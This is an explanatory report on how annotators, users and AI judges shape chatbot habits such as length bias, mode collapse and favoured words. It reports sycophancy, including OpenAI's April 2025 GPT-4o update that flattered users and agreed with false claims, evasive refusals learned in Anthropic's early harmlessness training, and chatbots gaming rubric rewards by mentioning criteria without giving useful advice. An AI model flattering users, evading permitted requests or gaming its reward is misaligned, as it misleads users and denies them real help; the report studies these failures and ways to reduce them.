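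The company does not say what the primary signal was. If it came from annotators' comparisons, as in InstructGPT, then annotators' judgements had been limiting the flattery that users' judgements encouraged. Unlike a contractor following guidelines, a user who clicks a thumbs-up is the person who has just been flattered.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem. The model did well on automatic evaluations, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also did well in a trial with a small number of users. This was weak reassurance, because such trials count thumbs-ups among their measures, and a model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well on them. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, mostly in tone and style, but OpenAI released the update because users liked it. OpenAI later called that decision wrong.

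The accounts establish that the updated model was more sycophantic and that restoring the old one removed the problem. They include no figures on how strongly the thumbs ratings favoured agreement, and no test of the update without those ratings. The ratings plausibly contributed, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the change they caused.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good. By September 2026, its Project Lily contractors were also working to make ChatGPT less sycophantic.

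### Sycophancy without human judges

A model acting as judge can also produce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading criteria for 20 desirable values, such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the criteria rewarded it anyway, including those for social harmony, which favored responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

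The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model on the judge's scores. Models trained to pursue a value agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test messages, compared with 36.9% for models trained towards the value's opposite. The rate was higher in the models trained to pursue the value for all 20 values tested. However, the difference was small, and the researchers had selected values likely to cause it. When they chose 20 values at random, pursuing some values increased inappropriate agreement and pursuing others reduced it.

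A model's prompt can matter more. Across 14 models, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points, without changing any weights. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. The users and their profiles were synthetic, so these figures do not show how often real users get such answers.

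### Length and formatting

Annotators have favoured longer responses since at least BlenderBot, whose evaluators preferred the version that enforced a minimum response length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) found that chosen responses in preference data are generally longer than rejected ones. It also tested ten common reward models on detailed, ordinary and concise answers from GPT-4, and all ten gave the detailed answers the highest scores and the concise answers the lowest.

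Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) show the whole chain most clearly in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of preferences. To see how much of the improvement in reward came from length, they compared the rewards of responses of similar length from before and after training. They also ran PPO with a reward that depended only on how close a response came to a target length.

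| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the preferences | Annotators | Readers' upvotes | Models |
| Average length before PPO, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that length does not explain | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the starting model, ordinary reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against the starting model, length reward only | 56% | 59% | 64% |

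Annotators chose the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, yet the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The reward model seems to have exaggerated a mild preference, probably because length is easier to detect than accuracy. RLCD shows that chatbots can also learn to write long answers from preferences that did not come from people.

The last row is weaker evidence of a problem than it looks. Models standing in for annotators chose the winners, and they may favour long answers themselves. On WebGPT, the model trained on length alone wrote 118 tokens on average, about half as many as the model trained on the ordinary reward. Picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding, so the model could lengthen its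 answers only by making them more descriptive.

Some of the preference for length is also legitimate, because extra text is a fault only when it adds nothing. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often want detail and sometimes ask for it.

The case is much weaker for lists and headings. Annotators in *Diverging Preferences* often disagreed about layout, so many of them disliked the more heavily formatted response. Demonstrations are at least as likely a source, since a model trained to imitate thousands of answers with bullet points can learn to use them without being rewarded for it.

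### Evasive refusals

Anthropic's early harmlessness training is one of the clearer cases. Bai and colleagues traced their chatbot's habit of recommending therapy partly to gaps in annotators' comparisons of responses. Anthropic's next paper on the subject, *Constitutional AI* (2022), drew a more direct link to annotators, reporting that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests.

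Anthropic asked crowdworkers to identify the more harmful of two responses, and an evasive response is rarely the more harmful one. The chatbot's habit of evasion therefore came as much from the question as from the crowdworkers' answers, and they did not necessarily prefer evasive responses. For its later tests, the company told crowdworkers to prefer responses that engaged with the request over evasive ones when both were harmless.

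Nobody has published an experiment in which Anthropic changed only the annotators' instructions and then trained a second chatbot on the new comparisons. Annotators' comparisons can clearly influence refusals, but so can demonstrations, since LIMA learned to refuse without a reward model.

### Uniform answers

Tuned models often give nearly the same answer each time, even when many answers would be acceptable. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when such models had to choose evenly among several options, they gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. Researchers call this mode collapse, where the mode is the most common answer. Optimising against a single reward model can cause this by amplifying a majority's preference, but annotators may also favour conventional text to begin with.

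Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, claim that annotators favor typical text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They took 6,874 pairs of responses with the same correctness score from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, and used a base model's probabilities to measure how typical each response was. An increase of one standard deviation in typicality raised the odds of annotators finding a response more helpful by 42% to 47%. The pairs were not matched on clarity, so annotators may have been rewarding text that was easier to read.

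The step from this preference to uniform answers is mathematical. Suppose the reward contains a bonus for typicality equal to α times the logarithm of the response's probability under the starting model. Among equally good responses, the optimum of RLHF is then

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$$

Any exponent above 1 makes responses that were already common even more likely relative to rarer ones. With the estimated α of 0.57 and a β of 0.1, the exponent would be 6.7, and a joke that was twice as likely as another would become about 100 times as likely.

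But the estimate of 0.57 comes from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole response. For jokes of 20 tokens, α is therefore 0.57/20, or about 0.03. The exponent is then about 1.3, and the more common joke becomes only 2.4 times as likely as the other. A weaker KL penalty would strengthen the effect, but the measured bias alone does not imply a collapse.

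Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that much of the narrowing happens before training uses any comparisons. They took versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from each stage, generated 16 responses to each prompt, and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

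| Version | Demonstrations | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | – | 93% |

Only two models wrote the demonstrations for Think. Instruct's demonstrations came from more sources, which may be why it kept more diversity when trained on them, although its training started from the Think model. Annotators' judgements can't be the main cause of diversity lost while a model is imitating other models.

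*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple and Carnegie Mellon University, also attributes the loss of variety to demonstrations. The researchers had Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models write stories beginning "Once upon a time" and compared features such as the setting and the main character's name. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but among the tuned versions, the larger models' stories were usually less varied. In the researchers' own training runs, diversity fell as they added demonstrations. A larger model can match a narrow set of examples more closely, so its output becomes narrower too.

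*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that imitation can leave a model either too varied or too uniform, depending on the model and the data.

Some loss of variety is harmless, because a model that stops making mistakes gives fewer different answers. Karouzos and colleagues found that judges preferred the tuned Olmo models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, though the tuned models' stories were 63% less diverse. Each reader gets a better story, but it is much like the stories other readers get.

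### Favoured words and expressed opinions

ChatGPT became known for overusing "delve". A popular explanation is that its annotators came from countries such as Nigeria, where the word is more common in formal English. OpenAI has not published where ChatGPT's annotators lived, and most of the InstructGPT contractors who answered OpenAI's survey were Filipino, Bangladeshi or American.

Juzek and Ward (2025) offer better evidence in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They looked for words that Llama uses more after learning from human feedback, then ran an experiment in which participants tended to prefer versions of a text that contained such words. This supports the idea that people reward these words and that tuned models use them more. However, the study did not test the reward model that would connect the two, and its participants were not the annotators whose choices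 had trained Llama. Models can also learn phrases by imitation, so one fine-tuned on conversations full of "As an AI language model" could pick up the phrase without anyone preferring it.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to American opinion polls with those of different social groups. OpenAI's models trained with human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal, well-educated and wealthier people than its base models did. InstructGPT's contractors were also well educated and might have favoured this change, but the resemblance doesn't show that their judgements caused it. The training also included demonstrations and OpenAI's own instructions, and nobody outside the company can check whether the politics of a response affected contractors' choices.

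Opinions can also become more uniform without shifting toward any particular view. Karouzos and colleagues found that Think lost 78% of the base model's diversity on prompts from PRISM, many of which were about values. Instruct's answers contradicted one another less often than the base model's did, so they varied less in position as well as in wording. Both Think and Instruct were trained largely on other models' answers.

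### What reduces these habits

Developers can correct the comparisons, the reward or the way they use the finished model. Singhal and colleagues balanced the comparisons in the WebGPT data so that longer answers no longer won more often. The correlation between reward and length disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Much of what it had learned from the annotators was evidently to favour longer answers. A form of data augmentation worked better, halving the correlation with no loss of accuracy. Rescaling the rewards during PPO cut the average response from 230 tokens to 128, and simulated annotators rated the results about as highly as before.

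Developers also need to correct for length when they test chatbots, or they may mistake longer answers for better ones. According to *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), AlpacaEval 2 does this by fitting a statistical model that predicts preferences partly from length, then removing the length term and predicting them again.

To keep training from increasing sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false claim. They prove that the smallest penalty that works is β log(*m*₁/*m*₀) when that is positive, and zero otherwise. In the example in which agreement always scored 0.1 higher, the penalty is 0.1, which exactly cancels the advantage. They have not trained a chatbot this way, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model chose among several responses.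 The method needs a reliable detector of agreement. If the detector is faulty, the chatbot may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

Sycophancy can also be reduced without new training. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation, and the reward model then selected less sycophantic responses. They also suggest combining the judgements of more people. Shapira and colleagues suspect that it would help to have one person write the prompt and another judge the responses, because the judge would be less likely to share the writer's mistake, but nobody has tested this.

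Prompting can recover some of the lost variety. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that asking for five responses with their probabilities, rather than one response at a time, made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. The probabilities may be unnecessary, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for many answers worked about as well. Springer and colleagues instead change the training. They put short topic labels before each document in pretraining and mask those labels during fine-tuning, so that the model learns from the demonstrations how to answer but not which topics to choose. On the story test, this closed about 85% of the diversity gap between a tuned 2.5-billion-parameter model and its base model.

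*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents at Anthropic that found methods to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including sycophancy. The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Such methods can work without anyone knowing whether a habit came from annotators, but they require a way to measure the habit. OpenAI's release tests had no such measure for sycophancy in April 2025.

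## How much of the annotation do people still do?

Nobody outside the leading AI companies knows what share of the annotation for their latest models is still human. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in these models is unknown, and that many teams new to RLHF skip human data because it is expensive and hard to collect. In published recipes, models now write most of the answers that other models are trained to imitate, and programs or models judge many of the results, though all of these substitutes still involve human decisions.

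### AI feedback based on written principles

AI feedback is ratings or comparisons made by a model instead of a person. The approach goes back to Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), which replaced annotators' judgements of harmfulness with 16 written principles and had models apply them in two stages.

In the first stage, a chatbot that was already helpful answered a harmful request, criticised its own answer in light of one of the principles, and rewrote it. After several rounds of this, Anthropic trained a new model to imitate the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the new model wrote two responses to each request, and another language model picked the one that better fitted a given principle. If it gave response A a probability of 0.8, the comparison was recorded with a soft label of 0.8. Anthropic then trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it for reinforcement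 learning, much as in ordinary RLHF.

People still made more than 40% of the comparisons that trained the reward model. They made about 135,000 for helpfulness, and an AI made about 183,000 for harmlessness. The chatbot that criticised its own answers had also learned to be helpful from human comparisons, and Anthropic's researchers chose the principles.

UltraFeedback and Nectar, both from 2023, used GPT-4 in place of annotators. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an improvement on loosely supervised crowdwork, but says GPT-4's accuracy limited the quality of the labels. GPT-4 also tends to prefer its own responses and those of models trained to write like it, and OpenAI's terms can restrict commercial use of such labels.

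### Answers written by models

To generate demonstrations, a developer collects requests, has a strong model answer them, discards answers that fail some check, and trains another model to imitate the rest. People write the requests, which determine what subjects the new model practises. According to Lambert, apart from making comparisons, annotators today mainly write requests and work on tasks at the limit of what models can do.

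A model that writes training answers also passes on what it learned from its own annotators. If they rewarded it for hedging, a student model trained on its answers can learn to hedge too, even if no annotator read those answers.

Even datasets with human labels contain mostly generated text. In HelpSteer3-Preference, people judged responses from 17 models to requests that real users had sent to ChatGPT. For longer conversations, Wang and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's earlier replies with replies from these models, so annotators read the user's original messages with a different assistant's answers between them.

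### Rewards that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, a program can often score a response without a judge. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times. The program compares each final answer with the known one and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If three attempts are right, the average reward is 0.375. Many training algorithms subtract this average, so each correct attempt gets +0.625 and each wrong one −0.375, and training makes the correct ones more likely. If all eight attempts fail, or all succeed, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time.

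Developers can also create comparisons automatically. Lambert's example is a request for a poem about a goldfish, with the rule that every sentence must begin with the letter *g*. The developer prompts a model once with this rule and once without it. The developer then records both poems in the dataset as responses to the request with the rule, and marks the one that obeys the rule as preferred.

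Someone still has to write the problem, the reference answer or the tests, and decide that nothing else matters. For the HelpSteer3 dataset, Wang and colleagues told annotators comparing code to consider its comments and style as well as its correctness. A reward model trained only on these comparisons picked the correct solution 54.8% of the time on one coding benchmark, where guessing would give 50%. They suspect the score was low because the benchmark measures only correctness. Tests are better than annotators' comparisons for checking whether a program works, but a program can pass every test and still be impossible for other programmers to maintain.

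### Criteria written by people and applied by models

Most requests have no answer that a program can check. For these, developers can give a model a rubric, such as the list of criteria for advising a tenant about a deposit. For each criterion, the model reads the request and the response and decides whether the response meets it. A program adds up the points, and training uses the total as the reward.

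The specialist who wrote the rubric chose the criteria and how many points each is worth, but the model judges whether an answer meets them. An answer that says "keep any evidence you have" might earn full points for "Mentions photographs or other evidence", though it would not help the tenant much. A chatbot trained on such scores can learn to mention everything in the rubric without giving useful advice.

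Models can also write the criteria, as they did with the guidelines for Skywork-Reward-V2. Liu and colleagues had annotators correct the guidelines for the pairs that the annotators judged, but nobody corrected the guidelines for the other pairs.

### What goes into open models

The developers of open models publish enough to separate some of the human data from the generated data.

| Model | From people | From models |
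|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (2025) | Some of the requests, including ones that real users typed to ChatGPT | Nearly all the answers to imitate, and both responses in each comparison |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (2025), reward model only | HelpSteer3 comparisons and votes from LMArena's visitors | The responses that people compared, and synthetic safety examples |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025) | Labels for part of a first set of about 1 million pairs | The other labels in that set, and the selection and relabelling of about 25 million more pairs |

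For many of Olmo 3's comparisons, Ettinger and colleagues paired an answer from a large Qwen3 model with one from a much smaller Qwen3 model and counted the large model's answer as preferred, without having a person or a model judge the two. The large model's answer is usually better, though not always, and labeling pairs this way takes little work.

Only about 4% of the pairs for Skywork-Reward-V2 came from the stage that involved human annotators. The annotators' judgements still influenced a much larger number of labels, because Liu and colleagues used them to find where the reward model was failing, choose similar pairs for models to label, and show those models examples of human choices.

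Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

### What the companies disclose

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes their training data as a mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Anthropic also hires workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". In September, Anthropic used almost the same words for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

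These passages confirm that people still compare responses for some of the most capable models. They do not give the number of workers, their pay or instructions, or the proportion of comparisons that came from AI, and they do not mention users' conversations. The list of tasks does not include writing answers, which would fit the general move towards generated demonstrations, but the private datasets could contain answers that specialists wrote.

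Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's contractors in 2026 comes from press reports, such as those on Project Lily. The company is more open about how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec, a public document, as its "formal framework for model behavior". On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

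OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. A model that has only learned which answers annotators liked may not know what to do with a new kind of request, so OpenAI wants its models to learn why the principles matter. OpenAI is exploring new training methods to help models learn the values and will share results later, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

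The Spec states OpenAI's aims and does not show what is in the training data. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's acknowledgement that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. The update also removes most of the detailed rules on style, and style should now adapt to what people prefer. OpenAI still has to find out what length, layout and tone people like, because it cannot learn this from written principles.

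### Human and AI labels compared

In the most direct test, Liu and colleagues tried different ways of checking a batch of public comparisons before adding them to a reward model's training data. When models alone did the checking, the reward model's average benchmark score rose by 0.1 points, which could be chance. When people did it, the score rose by 2.3 points. Showing the models similar pairs with human labels added 0.9 points.

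A second experiment makes this apparent advantage for people harder to interpret. In it, the same annotators checked three similar batches with different amounts of help.

| What annotators had | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | +0.4 |
| Also a model's notes on the pair, including a guideline | +1.1 |
| Also the full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants | +3.2 |

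Before any checking, reward models trained on the three batches differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 may not be real. Unaided people did little better than models alone. Most of the benefit came from people who could look things up and consult a model, although the rules required them to make the final decision themselves. Liu and colleagues call the result human annotation, but it supports combining people with AI more than it supports using people alone.

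HelpSteer3-Preference is a better source of purely human judgements because Wang and colleagues prohibited annotators from using language models. It contains 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 people. The annotators came from 77 countries and regions according to the paper, or more than 80 countries according to the slides. Three to five people judged each pair. Annotators needed a relevant degree to compare scientific answers and experience as software engineers to compare code.

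Wang and colleagues removed much of the disagreement before calculating the dataset's very high reported agreement, a weighted kappa of 0.89. For each pair of responses, they kept the three votes that agreed best, and dropped the pair if even those were more than two steps apart. Suppose five people vote 3, 3, 2, −2 and −3, where positive numbers favour one response and negative numbers the other. The dataset keeps 3, 3 and 2, so the vote appears nearly unanimous. They report almost the same agreement, 0.88, for HelpSteer2's comparisons, which went through similar filtering.

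Wang and colleagues trained copies of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model on different sets of comparisons. The table shows how often each resulting reward model picked the better response on two benchmarks.

| Training data | Who labelled it | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, everything | People | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| HelpSteer3, English parts only | People | 79.9% | 73.7% |
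| HelpSteer3, multilingual part only | People | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| INF-ORM | People and models | 76.3% | 66.9% |
| Skywork-Preference, an earlier Skywork dataset | People and models | 73.6% | 64.9% |

The human datasets did better, but they also differ from the others in size, requests and responses, so the labels may not be the reason. Wang and colleagues report a lead of more than five points on both benchmarks, but for each benchmark they used the part of HelpSteer3 that worked best. With the whole dataset, the lead over INF-ORM is about two points.

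Reward models trained on human labels also showed a familiar bias towards longer responses. The model trained on the English parts chose the correct response 84.6% of the time when both responses were concise, but 59.8% of the time when the wrong one was longer. The multilingual model, also trained on human labels, fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%, so the strength of this bias can vary considerably between human datasets.

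Skywork-Reward-V2 later scored 92.8% on RM-Bench and 80.0% on JudgeBench, with only 8 billion parameters and mostly model-made labels. The base models and much else differed, but a large dataset with a small, carefully used share of human labels can evidently produce a high-scoring model.

The quality of the AI judge matters a great deal, and judges are improving quickly. On JudgeBench, where one response in each pair is objectively correct, Liu and colleagues report scores of 59.8% for GPT-4o and 86.2% for o3-mini, a reasoning model, at its highest setting. They suggest that weak judges may explain why checking by models alone helped so little in their experiment. That finding may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026.

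On a benchmark of real human preferences, GPT-4o, which was instructed to pick the better answer, matched people's choices 67.7% of the time. The best standard version of Skywork-Reward-V2, which was trained on data selected with the help of human labels, matched them 77.3% of the time.

### Are AI judges circular?

One objection to AI feedback is that the judges learned from human ratings, so their labels repeat old human judgements, including the mistakes, but are treated as new evidence. If a judge learned from its annotators to favour long answers, its labels will favour long answers too, and collecting more of them will not correct the error.

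The usual reply is that a developer can inspect written principles much more easily than thousands of votes. Anyone can read 16 principles in a few minutes and object to one, but reading 135,000 comparisons wouldn't tell them what standard the votes imply. A person reading Claude Opus's criteria for social harmony, for example, could have deleted the line that rewarded leaving users' errors uncorrected.

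The reply is right about the principles, but reading a principle does not show how a judge will apply it. A judge that favors long answers can misapply even a good instruction such as "Choose the more honest response." The principles can also be vague where guidance is most needed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. A thousand votes on such cases would at least record what some people chose.

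Circularity is a serious problem only if no new information enters the process. A web search can show that a claim the judge accepted is false, and running a program can show that it fails. New human labels can expose the judge's errors on matters of taste. Liu and colleagues could not have found their reward model's failures without some labels that the model had not helped produce.

### Feedback from ordinary users

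Users are another source of human judgements. Some chatbots occasionally show a user two responses and ask which is better, and many have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Lambert notes that some companies train on this feedback and others use it only to evaluate their models. Algorithms such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization can train a model on a single thumbs-up, without a second response for comparison.

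| | Paid annotators | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Whose request they judge | Often a stranger's | Their own |
| Standard | Written instructions | Whatever they like |
| Time and checking | Paid time, sometimes with fact-checking | Usually a glance |
| Who takes part | People the company selects | People who choose to click |
| Cost of each judgement | From cents to many dollars | Almost nothing |

Users know what they wanted, which is their main advantage over annotators. An annotator may have to guess whether someone who asked about chest pain was worried or writing a novel. Users may also find out later whether the advice worked, although a rating they give straight away cannot reflect that.

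The people who rate a chatbot's responses can be unrepresentative of its users. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users are satisfied and 1% of them press thumbs-up, while 5% of the 100 dissatisfied users press thumbs-down. The company receives nine positive ratings and five negative ones, and might conclude that 64% of users were satisfied instead of 90%. A developer can still use these ratings to compare two versions of a chatbot, but only if the same sorts of people rate both.

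Users also respond to things that have little to do with the answer. Lambert says people can think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it replies too fast. ChatGPT once asked Lambert to choose between two responses with almost the same content, so OpenAI could have learned very little from the choice. Users cannot easily reward a correction they don't believe. OpenAI thinks thumbs ratings probably contributed to the flattery in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

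### Where people are hard to replace

People are hardest to replace in deciding what a chatbot should do. A model can draft principles, but however capable it is, somebody has to accept them and take responsibility for the result. That work requires few people, so it is no reason to expect companies to keep employing thousands of annotators.

How much people still judge individual responses depends on the subject. Programs have taken over much of the work in mathematics and code, where checks are easy to run and usually reliable. People have more to add on the quality of a story, the tone of a reply to someone in distress, or whether an answer suits readers in a particular country. No test settles these questions, and developers also want to know what people prefer. The 2025 results on predicting human preferences support this, but they compare older models as judges, and a newer one might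 predict those preferences much better.

The evidence for using specialists is weaker. Wang and colleagues knew of no evidence on how well models can imitate specialist annotators. They argued that specialists' labels must still be valuable because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were hiring specialists in 2025 despite having the strongest models. Companies have continued to recruit professionals since then. But a company may hire a doctor to write difficult questions, a rubric or a test for its next model, so the hiring does not show that a model would be worse than the doctor at choosing between two answers.
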